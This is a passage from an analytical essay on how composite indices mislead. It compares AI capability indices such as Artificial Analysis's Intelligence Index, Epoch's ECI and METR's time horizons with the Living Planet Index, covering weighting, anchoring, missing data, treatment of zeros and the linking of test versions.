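Reynolds argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026) that even carefully chosen weights do not settle whether the scores' units are comparable, whether a strength may offset a weakness, or whether the total supports any claim beyond the tests.

A gain of 0.05 on a legal test is not necessarily the same amount of improvement as a gain of 0.05 on a maths test, even if both are scored from 0 to 1. Zhang and Hardt (2024) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that progress on tests where points are easy to gain raises an average more than progress on hard ones. The LPI largely avoids this problem by averaging proportional changes, while IRT avoids it only if its assumptions about the curves hold.

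To show why offsetting matters, Reynolds imagines a law firm that uses AI to draft memos on two topics and will accept serious defects in at most 3% of them after lawyer review. On one topic, 1 memo in 200 has a serious defect, and on the other, 18 in 200 do. The combined rate is 4.75%, so if the firm looked only at that rate, it would reject both uses, although the evidence supports one of them. With a limit of 5%, it would accept both. Some failures, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, may be unacceptable however good the rest of the work is.

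Several tests in the Artificial Analysis index don't let success on most of a task make up for a serious failure. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks one of the task's prohibitions, or for a FrontierCode task if it fails an essential check. But the index itself lets high scores on some tests fully offset low scores on others, so a model that scored zero on all coding could still reach 75. A geometric mean would limit this. Scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Offsetting is a more serious problem in indices of AI risk, where a high score in one area could hide a missing safeguard in another.

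Adding more subjects to an index does not show what it predicts. Reynolds notes that good results in many subjects could reflect general ability or several narrower skills, much like the "deep" and "contingent" worlds described earlier. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks such as querying databases, and found that the models' rankings on the usual benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Roig works for the company that makes this test, and most of the models were open ones of modest size. By contrast, Ho and colleagues' capability estimates closely tracked METR's time horizons. Both findings can hold, because a general index can track large differences between generations of models and still be a poor guide to which of several similar models suits a particular office.

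### Tests as voters

An index-maker can rank models using only their order on each test, without adding scores. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that they win. Zhang and Hardt treat such a ranking as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. In one example, they add a fourth model, D, to three others ranked on nine tests.

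| Tests | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Three tests | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Two tests | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. After D joins, B leads with 19 wins in 27 to A's 16, even though A, B and C keep the same order relative to one another on every test. (The paper gives A 17 wins, but the orders above produce 16.)

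This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no voting method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any possible set of votes.
- It places one candidate above another whenever every voter does.
- Its order of two candidates does not depend on how voters rank the others.
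- No single voter always decides the result.

The problem occurs with real models too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models by accuracy, speed and answer length on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 subjects. But accuracy and speed often conflict, whereas capability benchmarks mostly agree. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that majority voting gives consistent rankings when the separate rankings share enough structure.

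In a weighted average with fixed weights, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are included. Elo ratings do depend on the other models, but Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. Adding a model to the ECI can slightly change other models' scores, because the software estimates all the scores together.

Rankings based on average scores are sensitive to the weight each test gets. Zhang and Hardt simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order. This affects the average in the same way as lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of replacements across tests that changed the ranking most. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests, a model could move about 45 places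 even though every test kept at least half its original answers. This is a worst case, and many of those models had similar scores. Across seven collections of tests, rankings were less stable in collections whose tests ranked models more differently.

Rankings by win rate are harder to manipulate than rankings by average score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to take first place. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median model needed 13 to top a ranking by average score and 22 to top one by win rate. On MMLU's 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. An index-maker who switches from averages to win rates therefore makes cheating harder, but adding a new model can then change the order of the existing ones.

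Ordinary changes to the weights affect rankings much less than the worst case. When *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building data dashboards, gave every topic equal weight, only two models changed places, and their margins of error overlapped. Removing any one topic moved no model by more than two places. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five benchmarks using only questions that did not favour particular model families. The new rankings correlated with the originals at a τ of 0.90 to 0.95, but the order of some nearly tied models depended on the choice of questions. They advise against treating a lead of less than one point as a real difference without evidence that it survives such changes.

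### The case for published weights

Every summary of several scores weights them. A plain average weights them equally, and an omitted test has a weight of zero. Choosing what to include is also a value judgement. Paruolo and colleagues make this point about the Human Development Index, whose designers chose income, education and life expectancy and decided that they were equally important.

If an index publishes its weights, readers can at least disagree with them. A company that needs a model mainly for coding can give coding more weight and see whether its preferred model still leads. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers a set of voting methods for this purpose, including some that rank models by a user's own preferences. Index-makers could also publish the weights at which the lead changes, such as the 44.4% in the example of models A and B, so that readers know which leads depend on the exact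 weights.

Anyone with the test scores and a spreadsheet can change the weights of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI's weights are harder to dispute because they come from fitting a statistical model to benchmark scores. A critic who thinks science should count for more has to change the benchmarks or the statistical model and re-estimate the whole index.

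## Baselines, short records and missing data

A group of animals keeps its full weight in the LPI even in a year when only one of its populations has data. This is most likely near the start of the index because, as Ritchie notes, very few populations have records that go back to 1970. Early records of AI models are also sparse, but the gaps cause a different problem.

### How one viper population halved an index

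The LPI's value in 2022 is the product of 52 average yearly changes:

I(2022) = 10^(λ(1970) + λ(1971) + … + λ(2021))

If one of these λs is too low by 0.1, every later value is multiplied by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, and accurate data from later years won't correct it. An error in 1974 lowers the final value by as much as the same error in 2020, but it also lowers all the values in between. Large errors are also more likely in early years, because each average contains fewer populations.

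Toszogyova and colleagues found an extreme case in which a single declining population of the viper *Vipera berus* represented all the land reptiles and amphibians of the Palearctic from 1974 to 1977. Removing its four records changed the final value of the region's land index from 0.826, a decline of 17%, to 1.721, a rise of 72%.

The weights explain how four records could do this. Reptiles and amphibians have 31.6% of the weight on Palearctic land, according to Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*. If they fall to a tenth of their former level while birds and mammals hold steady, the region's index changes by a factor of

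0.1^0.316 = 0.48

The two results for the Palearctic differ by the same factor, so a roughly tenfold fall in one viper population is enough to explain the gap.

The effect is much smaller in indices that cover more populations. Removing the four records raised the index for all land animals by 3.3 percentage points, which would raise the global index by about one point. The LPI's makers, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, have also left this population out since 2020, as they point out in a reply to their critics, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (2025). They recalculate the index without each population and each species in turn, and exclude any that has too much influence. Unlike trimming, this check looks for populations that noticeably change a regional or global result, whatever the quality of their data.

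Toszogyova and colleagues knew about the exclusion, but they found other cases in which one population still stood for a whole group, including Palearctic reptiles and amphibians again. All such cases, whether on land, in fresh water or at sea, fall at the start of the records for their group and region. New data will rarely help, because few newly added populations have counts from that long ago. The viper example is therefore a good reason to distrust the early part of a regional or national index, but it gives little reason to doubt the global 73%.

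### Starting in 1980, 1990 or 2000

Toszogyova and colleagues also suggested that a few populations declining in the 1970s could easily explain the low values of the whole index. McRae and colleagues tested this on the data behind the 2024 edition by leaving out the first one, two or three decades.

| First year | Index in 2020 | Total decline | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.277 | 72% | 2.5% |
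| 1980 | 0.337 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 0.429 | 57% | 2.8% |
| 2000 | 0.598 | 40% | 2.5% |

The headline figure depends heavily on the starting year, but the yearly rate hardly does. Sparse data from the 1970s therefore cannot explain the global decline, which is slightly faster without them. The test cannot detect a bias that lowers the index by a similar amount every year, because the rates in the last column would be equally steady. Critics say that populations with few counts, or with counts of zero, produce such a bias.

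### Populations with few counts

In the earlier example of a stable population of three animals, one survey counted 3 and then 5, another counted 3 and then 1, and the index fell to 0.75. The example depends on when the mistakes happen. Both surveys get the first count right and the second one wrong. If surveyors make the same mistakes just as often in the first count, they will also record falls from 5 to 3 and rises from 1 to 3, and the four changes cancel:

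5/3 × 1/3 × 3/5 × 3/1 = 1

Random miscounts therefore push two-count series downwards on average only if the first count tends to be too high relative to the second. This could easily happen if ecologists begin counting where animals seem plentiful. If they first count 5 animals in a population of 3, the next count will usually be lower. Toszogyova and colleagues observe that ecologists typically start with established populations rather than newly emerging ones.

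Populations with few counts show steeper declines. In Toszogyova and colleagues' analysis, dropping those with only two counts reduced the global decline by 14.3 percentage points. They found an effect from the number of counts but not from the length of the record in years. The index's makers found a similar pattern when they tested the 2024 version. Dropping populations whose records spanned less than five or ten years moved the final value by 7 and 4 points, respectively. Dropping those with fewer than 3, 5 or 10 counts had a larger effect, but it also removed 21%, 39% and 59% of the data.

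Our World in Data reports that excluding series of under ten years from the 2026 edition reduces the decline from 73% to 40%. Over 52 years, that is the difference between losing 2.5% and 1% a year. Our World in Data describes the excluded series as short "in length", but its thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 are the same ones that Deinet and colleagues applied to the number of counts, so the 2026 figure probably refers to the number of counts too.

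### Why the makers keep them

McRae and colleagues accept that sparsely counted populations decline faster on average, but they argue that the cause may be the species involved rather than the sparse counting. Ecologists count birds and mammals in rich countries every year, but may survey a threatened frog in a tropical forest only twice in twenty years. According to the Living Planet Index's *About the Index*, almost all amphibian series in the 2026 database are short, and long records often come from species that are doing better.

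McRae and colleagues applied their critics' preferred filter to show what the index would lose. The filter treats zeros as missing, then drops every series with fewer than five counts.

| Land populations | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palearctic | 2,267 | 1,853 | 18% |
| North America | 3,050 | 2,396 | 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,011 | 435 | 57% |
| Indo-Pacific | 828 | 333 | 60% |
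| Central and South America | 811 | 172 | 79% |

Toszogyova and colleagues expect the weights to make up for the lost coverage. But a region's weight doesn't shrink with its data, so 172 populations would have to represent the land animals of Central and South America, one of the most species-rich regions. Strict filtering would make single populations more influential there, which is the problem the viper illustrates. It would also discard findings that ecologists consider important. For example, a minimum of three counts would remove all the data from a study of African savanna raptors that compared two surveys 20 to 40 years apart and found declines across 42 species.

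The makers also cite Wauchope and colleagues (2019), who deleted counts from long records of bird numbers to see whether the remaining counts showed the same trend. When the remaining counts showed a statistically significant trend, its direction was usually right. This is reassuring about individual populations, but an index also depends on the sizes of the trends, and it includes trends that are not significant.

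A closer test would be to thin the long records in the same way and recalculate the whole index. The species would stay the same, so any extra decline would come from the sparse counting. Without such a test, the 40% figure cannot be taken as the true decline, because the filter changes which animals are in the index. But the 73% figure does depend more than slightly on how the data are treated.

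### What to do with a zero

The LPI uses the logarithm of the ratio between two counts, which is undefined if either count is zero. To avoid this, its makers add 1% of the population's average count to every count in any series that contains a zero.

Suppose surveyors count 100 animals in 1990 and none in 2000. The software adds 1 to each count, making them 101 and 1, a fall by a factor of about 100. If it added 0.1 instead, the fall would be by a factor of about 1,000. Nothing in the data favours one constant over the other.

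McRae and colleagues reply that the index caps any yearly change at a factor of ten, and that their critics switched the cap off, which increased the effect of the critics' changes by 9%. The cap does limit a fall to zero from one year to the next, but it has no effect in the example above, because the software fills the gap with ten equal yearly falls of 37%, each well within the limit.

In the database, more series end in zeros than begin with them, which pulls the index down. If zeros were equally common at both ends, they would only add noise. Ecologists record the loss when a species disappears from a site they monitor, but they have little reason to start monitoring a place where it does not live. They often start counting only after a species has arrived, so the gain from zero goes unrecorded.

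Toszogyova and colleagues recalculated the index, in an edition with data up to 2018, with all zeros treated as missing.

| | Decline with zeros | Decline without zeros |
|---|---|---|
| World | 67% | 48% |
| Land | 63% | 29% |
| Fresh water | 82% | 63% |
| Sea | 47% | 47% |

Some of these zeros record local extinctions, and a wildlife index that ignored extinctions would miss the worst outcome. Others were recorded because surveyors missed a rare animal or came in the wrong season. Deinet and colleagues would like to treat the two kinds differently, but the original studies often don't contain enough information to tell them apart. Researchers in Canada were able to inspect every series. They judged that most zeros were missed observations and excluded every zero, which had a negligible effect on the Canadian index.

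Toszogyova and colleagues propose a separate measure for local extinctions and new arrivals, since an absent population has no meaningful growth rate. This seems the better solution in principle because it would report extinctions without an arbitrary constant, but it would mean giving up the convenience of a single number. *Navigating methodological decisions*, a study of the Canadian index, reports no clear consensus among ecologists on how to treat zeros, the minimum number of counts or the baseline year.

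### The thin early record of AI

Unlike the LPI, indices of AI capability are not chained. The ECI estimates each model's capability from that model's own scores and the benchmarks it took, so an error in GPT-4's estimate does not carry over to GPT-5's. A weak early record makes the early part of the chart uncertain, and any trend line that starts there.

Epoch AI normally leaves out models released before 2023 because so few have enough scores. For a retrospective analysis, it included earlier models with as few as three scores. But it still found only two usable points at the frontier for 2019 and 2020, so it began the analysis in December 2021.

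| Model | Released | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175B) | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

GPT-4's range covers 18 points, almost as much as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so the top of GPT-4's range implies a horizon about twelve times as long as the bottom. InstructGPT's range is wider, at nearly 32 points. Epoch advises caution with the estimates for pre-2023 models.

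The ranking of the models is much more reliable than these ranges suggest. When Epoch added the sparser early data, the biggest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's move from 97th to 102nd. The ranges of neighbouring models also tend to shift together, so the order of two models can be known even when their ranges overlap.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness at its starting point. In Epoch's copy of METR's data, GPT-2's horizon is two seconds, with a range from practically zero to about eight seconds. A straight line on a logarithmic chart from GPT-2 to GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, implies a doubling time of about six months. If GPT-2's true horizon were eight seconds, the doubling time would be about seven months. METR's published trend is less sensitive because it uses all the frontier models, but a model alone at one end of the chart still affects the slope more than one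 in the middle.

### What two fixed models do to everyone else

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range at all in Epoch's data. This is not because Epoch knows their capabilities perfectly. They are the anchor models, which hold the scale in place. The current procedure, described in Epoch AI's methodology, generates thousands of plausible sets of capabilities on a raw scale and converts each set separately:

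ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C(Sonnet)) / (C(GPT-5) − C(Sonnet))

Here each C is a capability on the raw scale. Whatever the raw values are, the formula gives Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. The uncertainty about these two anchors appears instead in the ranges for all the other models, because those ranges describe positions relative to the anchors.

The formula also magnifies uncertainty far from the anchors. Suppose the raw distance between Sonnet and an older model is known exactly, but the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 might be 10% smaller than the best estimate. Each ECI point would then represent a smaller raw distance, so an older model at 110 would drop to 107.8, and one at 90 would drop to 85.6. A future model at 170 would rise to 174.4. Uncertainty about the gap between two models from 2024 and 2025 therefore creates wider uncertainty about models from 2022, on top of the uncertainty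 from their few scores.

Similarly, the LPI's value for 1970 is 1 by definition, however few animals ecologists counted that year, so only later values show uncertainty. If WWF set the year 2000 to 1 instead, the margin of error would disappear in 2000 and reappear in 1970. In both indices, the index-maker chooses which point has no margin of error, so that point is not necessarily the best measured.

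The anchors also make it risky to compare models by their published ranges alone. A better way to judge whether one model is ahead of another is to calculate the difference between their scores in each plausible set and see how often it is positive. This removes the uncertainty that the anchors add to both scores.

### Entry rules and clipped scores

The ECI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, a much stricter rule than the LPI's, which admits a population with two counts. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range.

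Extreme scores are less informative than extreme counts. An ecologist who correctly counts zero animals knows the population size, but a model that scores zero on a hard maths benchmark could have almost any low level of ability.

Epoch's statistical model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so the software changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. This clipping resembles the constant that the LPI adds to its zeros. On ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, a model with an expected score of 0.1% is 33 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty, and one with an expected score of 0.01% is 44 points below. If a model's position depended only on a clipped zero, the choice of limit could move it by several points. The entry rule largely prevents this, because four scores in the informative range limit the model to a narrower part of the scale.

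The LPI has no such protection. If a population has only two counts and one is zero, its trend in the index depends almost entirely on the added constant. Epoch's protection reduces its coverage, as it would the LPI's. The excluded models include most of those from before 2023 and models that few people tested, and could include a new leader whose scores on older benchmarks are nearly all above 90%, so they are not a random sample.

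### Gaps that follow a pattern

Missing data do little harm to a trend if the gaps are random, because the remaining data are still a fair sample. Costa checked whether the gaps are random for two measurements that forecasters often want to combine: the computing power used to train a model and its time horizon. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained model to itself, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model.

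| | Both measurements | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems in the audit have both a compute estimate and a horizon, although 43 have a compute estimate and 26 have a horizon. If the gaps were random, about 18 would have both. The overlap is smaller because no open-weight system has a horizon, and compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026.

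A curve fitted to those seven systems would describe only a small group of older closed models. Costa argues that treating the gaps as random turns companies' disclosure habits into a statistical assumption. Adding another hundred open-weight models with known compute but no horizon would not help, because there would still be only seven usable systems.

Costa's sample has no horizons for open-weight models, but Epoch's copy of METR's data does. Its 33 models include DeepSeek-R1, with a horizon of 27 minutes, and Kimi K2 Thinking, with 54. As in Costa's sample, though, compute estimates are more often missing for closed models. All nine open-weight models have a numerical estimate, compared with six of the 24 closed ones.

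Filling gaps with estimates can make an analysis circular. In its notes, Epoch estimates the compute used for several closed models, including Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4, from their benchmark scores. It keeps these estimates out of the compute column. Anyone who used them to study how capability depends on compute would be assuming part of the answer, because the estimates are themselves based on capability.

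### Scores that developers don't publish

Developers also choose which benchmark results to announce. Suppose a company tests a model on ten benchmarks, and its scores vary around the level expected from its general ability, with a standard deviation of three points. If the company publishes only the five best results, their average will be about 2.2 points above the expected level, even if every score is correct.

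IRT does not remove this error. Epoch's method handles a missing score well when the reason is unrelated to how the model would have done, such as when the benchmark did not exist yet. It cannot detect when a company left a score out because it was bad. An index avoids the problem if its publisher tests every model on the same benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis does, provided that developers don't influence which models or settings are tested.

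Selective reporting raises the level of an index more than it changes the trend, as long as the practice stays the same. If all companies inflate their results by the same two points every year, the slope is unaffected. A spurious trend appears when the practice changes, for example if independent testers supplied most of the early scores and developers supply most of the recent ones. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this happens, because they don't see the unpublished scores. Costa classes 76% of the quantitative results in the audit as laboratory releases, but most of those come from METR, which evaluates models and doesn't sell them, so the figure doesn't show how selective AI companies are.

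### Which humans?

Many claims about AI use people as the baseline. Suppose a model scores 70% on a physics test, undergraduates average 55% and researchers average 85%. An index that sets human performance at 100 would score the model at 127 against the undergraduates and 82 against the researchers. If the index-maker switched from undergraduates to researchers between versions, the model's score would fall by about a third even though the model hadn't changed.

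A human baseline depends on the test conditions as much as on the people tested. Someone who has one hour for a three-hour task will probably fail, but the same person might succeed in an afternoon, or in half an hour with a search engine and a working program to start from. A single old score should not be treated as a measure of human ability in general. Costa therefore asks researchers to state who took part and how expert they were, give people and models the same tools and time, repeat the measurements, and record who was excluded.

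METR's time horizon is especially sensitive to the choice of human baseline, because it is measured in human time. If the gap between METR's contractors and the regular maintainers of its code applied to all its tasks, timing the maintainers instead would make every horizon 5 to 18 times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, models would then reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later.

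The doubling time would stay at seven months, because dividing every horizon by the same number shifts a line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the maintainers' advantage depends on the length of the task. Familiarity with a project might save little time on a one-minute question but much more on a week's work. If, say, the maintainers' time grew in proportion to the contractors' time raised to the power 0.8, a doubling time of seven months would become almost nine.

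Missing data affect the human times too. METR bases most of its task lengths only on successful attempts, leaving out people who gave up. If half the participants finish a task in eight hours and the others abandon it after twelve, its length is still eight hours. Failures are likely to be more common on long tasks, so this method probably understates how long the hardest tasks take a typical skilled person, and also understates the horizons of the best models.

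## What happens when tests are replaced

In August 2025 the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was 69. About a year later it was 61, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 and its competitors had advanced too. Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the index's tests with harder ones, so the lower score doesn't mean that the best models had got worse.

### Nine versions in a year

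The version history from Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index for 2026. Some only adjusted the grading, but five changed which tests count.

| Version | Tests removed | Tests added or upgraded | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 50 |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench | New versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | 60 |
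| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 53 |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, new versions of Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and CritPt | 58 |

The three tests removed in January were a multiple-choice exam, a set of programming problems and a maths competition. One of their replacements, GDPval-AA, has models produce the kinds of documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations make. VentureBeat reported that the change lowered the top score from 73 to 50.

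Better models then pushed the top score up again. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, after two more rounds of changes, Artificial Analysis had two models tied for first at 53, and in October it put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A chart of these top scores would make AI appear to get much worse in January and again in September.

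By October, six of January's ten tests had been dropped and the other four had been revised. The category weights also changed, with "general" going from 25% of the total in January to 18% in June, 30% in September and back to 25% in October.

### Why the firm changes its tests

Artificial Analysis gives three main reasons for replacing tests. Some had saturated, including IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The firm also wants tasks that resemble real work. Finally, it wants to make cheating harder, so it has moved weight towards tests whose questions or answers are private. These tests' share of the weight doubled to 40% in version 4.2 and reached 60% in version 5.0.

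These are good reasons to update an index that helps customers choose between current models, but updates make it harder to keep the scale steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, until the frontier was moving too fast to wait any longer.

When Artificial Analysis removed the easier problems from the physics test CritPt, the test became better at distinguishing the best models but worse at distinguishing older ones. For version 5.0, it took 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 easier ones, it would score about 78% on the full set. An older model that could solve 20 of the easier problems and none of the hard ones would score 29% on the full set but zero on the remaining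 40, the same as a model that could solve nothing.

### The same models on different versions

A new version changes the gaps between models as well as their scores. Three models had scores in both July, on version 4.1, and September, on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
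| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, doubled from three points to six without either model changing.

GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 on version 5.0, while GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from at least 42 to 32. Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model was now 12 points behind the leader, compared with three points on version 4.3. The new tests probably explain most of the wider gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, most open-weight models scored under 10%, while the leader scored 63%. Someone who saw only the two gaps might think that open-weight developers had suddenly fallen further behind.

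Sometimes a new version changes the order of the models. Before the January update, according to the news site Aigazine, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. On version 4.0, Opus 4.5 was ahead. To get both models right, a formula that converts old scores into new ones would have to give 73 a lower new score than 70.

Scores can also change when the list of tests stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three tests to a newer AI grader and adopted a corrected version of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, more than the one-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

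### Three ways to join two versions

To draw a single line across a change of version, an analyst needs at least one model with scores on both versions and a rule for converting the other scores. Suppose one model scores 73 on the old version and 50 on the new one, and a later model scores 60 on the new one. The analyst must use the rule to estimate what the later model would have scored on the old version.

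| What stays constant | Calculation | Later model on the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio of the two scores | 60 × 73/50 | 87.6 |
| The difference between them | 60 + (73 − 50) | 83 |
| The ratio of their odds | 1.5 × 2.70 = odds of 4.06 | 80.2 |

(The third rule treats each index score as a success rate. A score of 60 then has odds of 1.5, and the odds of the shared model are 2.70 times as high on the old version as on the new one.)

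All three rules fit the shared model perfectly, so its two scores aren't enough to tell which rule is right. But the later model gains 14.6 points under the first rule and 7.2 under the third, so an analyst using the first would report about twice as much progress as one using the third. Under the ratio rule, a score of 70 on the new version would become an impossible 102 on the old one. The odds rule always stays below 100, but other rules do too, so this alone doesn't make it correct.

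The choice of shared model can matter even more. Suppose that an analyst wants to convert Opus 5.5's score of 58 on version 5.0 to the scale of version 4.1, using the difference rule twice. If GPT-6 Astra provides the first link and Fable 5 the second, the result is

58 − 4 + 10 = 64

If GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 provide the links, it is at least

58 + 10 + 13 = 81

The first result is more credible because Astra and Fable 5 were closer to the top. But a record-breaking model rarely has a close match among older ones, so the analyst usually has to extend the link beyond the range of the shared models, where the rules give the most different results.

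### Measured links

With several shared models, an analyst can measure the link instead of assuming it. Costa fits this equation:

g(new score) = a + b × g(old score)

Here g is the chosen scale, such as raw scores or log-odds. If the slope b is 1, the new test shifts every model's score by the same amount on that scale, and the pace of progress looks the same. If b is above 1, the new test widens the gaps between models, so progress looks faster.

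Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizon. Costa measured their horizons in doublings and found that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (slope 1.206, 95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. Dividing METR's earlier doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to METR's revised figure of 89.

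Costa's other comparison involves MMLU, which has four answer options per question, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Six systems have scores on both.

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Normal curve | 1.043 |
| Raw scores | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of raw scores | 1.984 |

The new test looks like a plain shift in difficulty on the first two scales, but on the other two, the same twelve scores make it seem to widen the gaps between models. An analyst who linked the two tests' raw scores by a constant difference would therefore exaggerate progress after the switch.

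Costa does not conclude that log-odds is the right scale. The two tests differ in their questions, their answer options and how much reasoning they require, so they may not measure quite the same ability. Few systems took both tests, so the 95% interval for the log-odds slope is wide, from 0.793 to 1.159, and the comparison can reliably detect only a large departure from 1.

### Tests for different ages

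Exam boards regularly replace their questions and still publish comparable scores. The makers of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, write each new edition to the same specification and aim for the same difficulty, so the statistical adjustment between editions, called equating, only has to correct small differences.

AI tests are harder to join because their makers intend each new one to be more difficult, and often to cover different work. A closer counterpart in schools is vertical scaling, which places tests for different ages on one scale. A maths paper for 13-year-olds is useless for measuring most nine-year-olds, so test-makers use shared questions to link the papers for neighbouring year groups, joining age nine to age 10, then age 10 to age 11, and so on.

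The result depends on the links between the test papers. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, the combined error over four links has a standard deviation of four points. If every link is one point too generous, the errors add up. The subject also changes, from mostly arithmetic to a good deal of algebra, so a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same kind of ability as one near the bottom. Different methods of vertical scaling have led to different conclusions about whether the gap between strong and weak pupils widens as they get older.

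AI researchers have an advantage over schools because a saved model, unlike a pupil, can take a new test years later without having learned anything since. But old models tend to score close to zero on new tests, and scores in that range are the least informative. Researchers therefore need models of intermediate ability that do reasonably well on both the old and new tests.

### A separate index for progress

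In June 2026, Artificial Analysis still described its Intelligence Index as a way to track AI progress. When it launched version 5.0 of that index in October, it introduced a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the new index as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. The firm uses the Progress Index for that page's charts over time and still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

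IRT removes the artificial drops, because low scores on a new test raise its estimated difficulty instead of lowering the models' estimated capability. But IRT still requires an estimate of how steeply scores on each test rise with capability. In the earlier example, the later model would score 80 on the old version if both versions had the same slope, as under the odds rule. It would score 86 if the new version's slope were half as steep, and 77 if it were twice as steep. One shared model is not enough to determine which is right, because estimating a slope requires several models of different capability.

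### Chain drift

Replacing the tests also makes costs harder to compare across versions. GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting cost an average of $3.26 per task on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.0. For Claude Fable 5.1, the average rose from $7.63 to $13.04. The two versions used different tasks, so these figures do not show that the models became more expensive for the same work.

Price statisticians have long had to deal with products that disappear and are replaced by others. One solution is to calculate each month's price change using only products that were also available the month before, then multiply these changes together. But the resulting chained index can end up at the wrong level even if every monthly change is correct, a problem statisticians call chain drift.

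A sale in a shop can cause it. Suppose that shoppers divide their spending equally between coffee and tea, and that coffee then goes on sale at half price. They stock up, and coffee's share of spending rises to 80%. The next week the price goes back to normal, but the cupboards are full and coffee's share falls to 20%. A common type of index weights each price change by the average of the shares before and after it. Coffee's fall therefore gets a weight of 65% and its rise a weight of 50%:

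0.5^0.65 × 2^0.50 = 0.90

The index has fallen by 10%, although both prices are back where they started. When spending returns to an equal split the following week, the index stays at 0.90 because no price changes.

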